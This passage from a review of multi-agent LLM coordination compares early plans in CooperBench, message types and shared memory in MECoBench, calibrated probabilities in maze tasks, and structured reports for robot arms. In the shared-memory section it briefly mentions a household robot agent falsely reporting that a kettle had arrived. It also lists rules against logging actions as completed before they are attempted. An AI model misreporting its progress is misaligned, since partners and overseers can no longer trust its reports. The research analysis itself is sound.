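| Corrected probabilities (mazes) | Does not apply | Higher | Short messages, but needs training data | Experimental |
| Structured reports (robot arms) | Not compared with dialogue | Similar, possibly higher in mixed teams | Much lower | Experimental |

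### Early plans and exact line numbers

In CooperBench, pairs of agents that sent a plan in their first message had merge conflicts in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for other pairs. The difference was significant at seven of eight difficulty levels, so agents planning more on easy tasks can't fully explain it. Differences between models still might, since a model that plans early may also be better at avoiding conflicts in other ways.

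Runs without conflicts also had more exact references, averaging 33 mentions of line numbers and 13 of file paths, compared with 23 and 10 in runs with conflicts. Agents in the conflict-free runs sent about two plans for every question, while those in the other runs sent 1.3. Khatua and colleagues think that questions are a symptom of trouble, which seems right, because an agent that already understands its partner's plan has less to ask.

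None of these figures measures success, and in CooperBench fewer conflicts didn't clearly raise it. CooperBench also reports that improving the prompts brought only marginal gains, which is a reason not to expect much from telling agents to plan early.

In some successful pairs, one agent set out two options, each stating what both agents would do, and the other picked one. This reduces the negotiation to a choice that one word can settle. Such exchanges were rare, and Khatua and colleagues present them as examples, not as a tested method.

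### Concrete requests and shared memory

Liu and colleagues classified the messages in MECoBench by keyword. The table shows how much higher or lower the success rate was in episodes with each kind of message than in episodes without it.

| Kind of message | Parallel | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a particular action ("grab the second apple") | +12.2 points | +13.1 points |
| Own plan | +4.6 | +16.9 |
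| Own location | +9.1 | +7.6 |
| Report of an object found | +5.0 | −6.7 |
| Broad division of work ("I'll handle the kitchen") | +1.9 | −11.5 |
| Question about the partner's state or location | −10.1 | −15.5 |

Concrete requests seem to work better than broad divisions of work, perhaps because the partner can act on them at once. But these figures combine 15 models whose success rates on parallel tasks ranged from 12.5% to 93.8%, so the difference may arise because better models write more concrete requests. Episodes with questions also involved more objects and more reports of being stuck, so the questions probably didn't cause the failures.

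The evidence for shared memory is stronger because Liu and colleagues changed the channel themselves. The agents read and edited one common record instead of sending messages. The record listed each agent's location, what it was holding, the job it had claimed, and progress on each goal. With Qwen3-VL models, the shared record raised success on parallel tasks and used far fewer tokens than messages. The agents also made faster early progress and had fewer conflicts.

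The rules for the record address several of the household robots' mistakes. An agent may not enter an action as completed before attempting it. It may mark a goal as satisfied only after the simulator confirms it, and it may not guess what its partner has done. The first rule alone could have stopped the false report about the kettle. Since the experiment introduced the record and all its rules together, it doesn't show which part helped.

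Shared memory lowered success on sequential tasks, probably because a handover requires two agents to meet at the right moment. Agents can use a shared record to see who has claimed an object, but it is less useful for knowing where a partner is at that moment.

More discussion does not reliably raise success. In another version, where agents could exchange several rounds of messages before acting, the share of conflicting actions in Gemma pairs on parallel tasks fell from 1.9% to 0.1%, but percent complete also fell, from 94.5% to 85.5%, and success fell from 83.3% to 80.2%. The drop in success is only three tasks and may be chance, but the pattern resembles the household study's on a small scale. Putting one agent in charge cut conflict to 0.3% and raised success to 86.5%, also a difference of three tasks.

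### Probabilities instead of full text

Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, tested much shorter messages. Two agents must find the way through a small maze. Each has a map with half the cells hidden, but together the maps show every cell. The agents take turns recommending the next move, and the last speaker's choice is final.

GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano agents solved almost no mazes when they received their partner's full response. The task itself wasn't too hard, since GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of the mazes when it had the whole map.

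In principle, a probability is a better message than a recommendation. Suppose the answer to a question is yes or no, and Alice's first clue makes yes 70% likely. Bob has a clue that lowers this to 55%. If they exchange probabilities, Alice can work out Bob's clue from his 55%. She can then interpret a second clue of her own, which lowers the probability to 45%, so the best answer is no. If they exchange only their current answers, both say yes. Alice can't tell whether Bob's clue lowered the probability to 55% or raised it to 85%, so she sticks with yes. In Shi and colleagues' version of this puzzle, exchanging only answers leads to the wrong choice a quarter of the time.

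This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, so that, for example, moves an agent rates as 70% likely to be right are right 70% of the time. The probabilities the models wrote down were not calibrated, and with three of the four models, sending them was no better than naming a move.

The researchers then trained a small program on 100 solved mazes to correct the probabilities in each round. After four rounds, the corrections at least doubled the success rate for all four models compared with uncorrected probabilities.

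Not all of that gain comes from better communication. The mazes run from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. With GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with an even split between down and right did about as well as the trained program. With GPT-5, the trained program did slightly better than the rule. The correction also seems to apply to the last speaker's answer, so it could improve the result even if the agents learned nothing from each other.

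Household robots couldn't use this method directly, because their messages have to cover more than a choice among four moves. But a robot that reported 40% confidence that the kettle had arrived would at least give its partner a reason to check.

### Structured reports instead of dialogue

Another option is to let an ordinary program resolve clashes. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with simulated robot arms in *Communication-Efficient Digital-Twin Coordination for Heterogeneous LLM Embodied Agents over Computing Power Networks*. Each arm chooses an action and sends a short coded report stating which shared spot the action will occupy, whether another arm has to act at the same time, and what must already be true, such as a cabinet door being open.

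A server applies fixed rules to the reports. If two arms need the same spot, one has to stop. If an arm needs a partner that isn't ready, it has to wait. The server doesn't tell an arm what to do instead, and no arm has to interpret a message in ordinary language.

| Method | Success rate | Bytes sent per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Structured reports | 64.0% | 43 |
| Dialogue, RoCo design | 58.0% | 3,147 |
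| Dialogue, AutoGen group chat | 70.0% | 3,911 |
| One language model directing all arms | 66.7% | 113 |
| Conventional scheduling program | 73.3% | 84 |

The clear benefit of structured reports is that they needed 73 to 90 times less data than dialogue. Their success rate was between those of the two dialogue systems. Distinguishing a 6-point difference from chance would take about 500 episodes per method, and the experiment seems to have been much smaller. The conventional scheduler, which coordinated the arms without a language model, had the highest success rate.

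Structured reports may also help success when team members differ in ability. In the most uneven teams, the dialogue systems succeeded 53% and 57% of the time, compared with 67% for structured reports. One possible explanation is that the weakest model's messages confuse the others. All the models were very small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, so stronger ones might not have this problem.

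In the same study, AutoGen's success rate on a sorting task rose from 43.7% with one round of discussion to 62.1% with four and 63.3% with six. Yang and colleagues didn't test a condition without dialogue, but their result is the opposite of the household study's, where success fell as the number of messages grew.

They also switched off the rules that resolve clashes. Failed attempts at an action rose from 5.5 to 7.1 per episode, and the success rate fell from 71% to 53%. The researchers describe success as nearly unchanged in this test, which doesn't match their own figures. If the figures are right, preventing clashes raised success here without requiring the arms to discuss anything.
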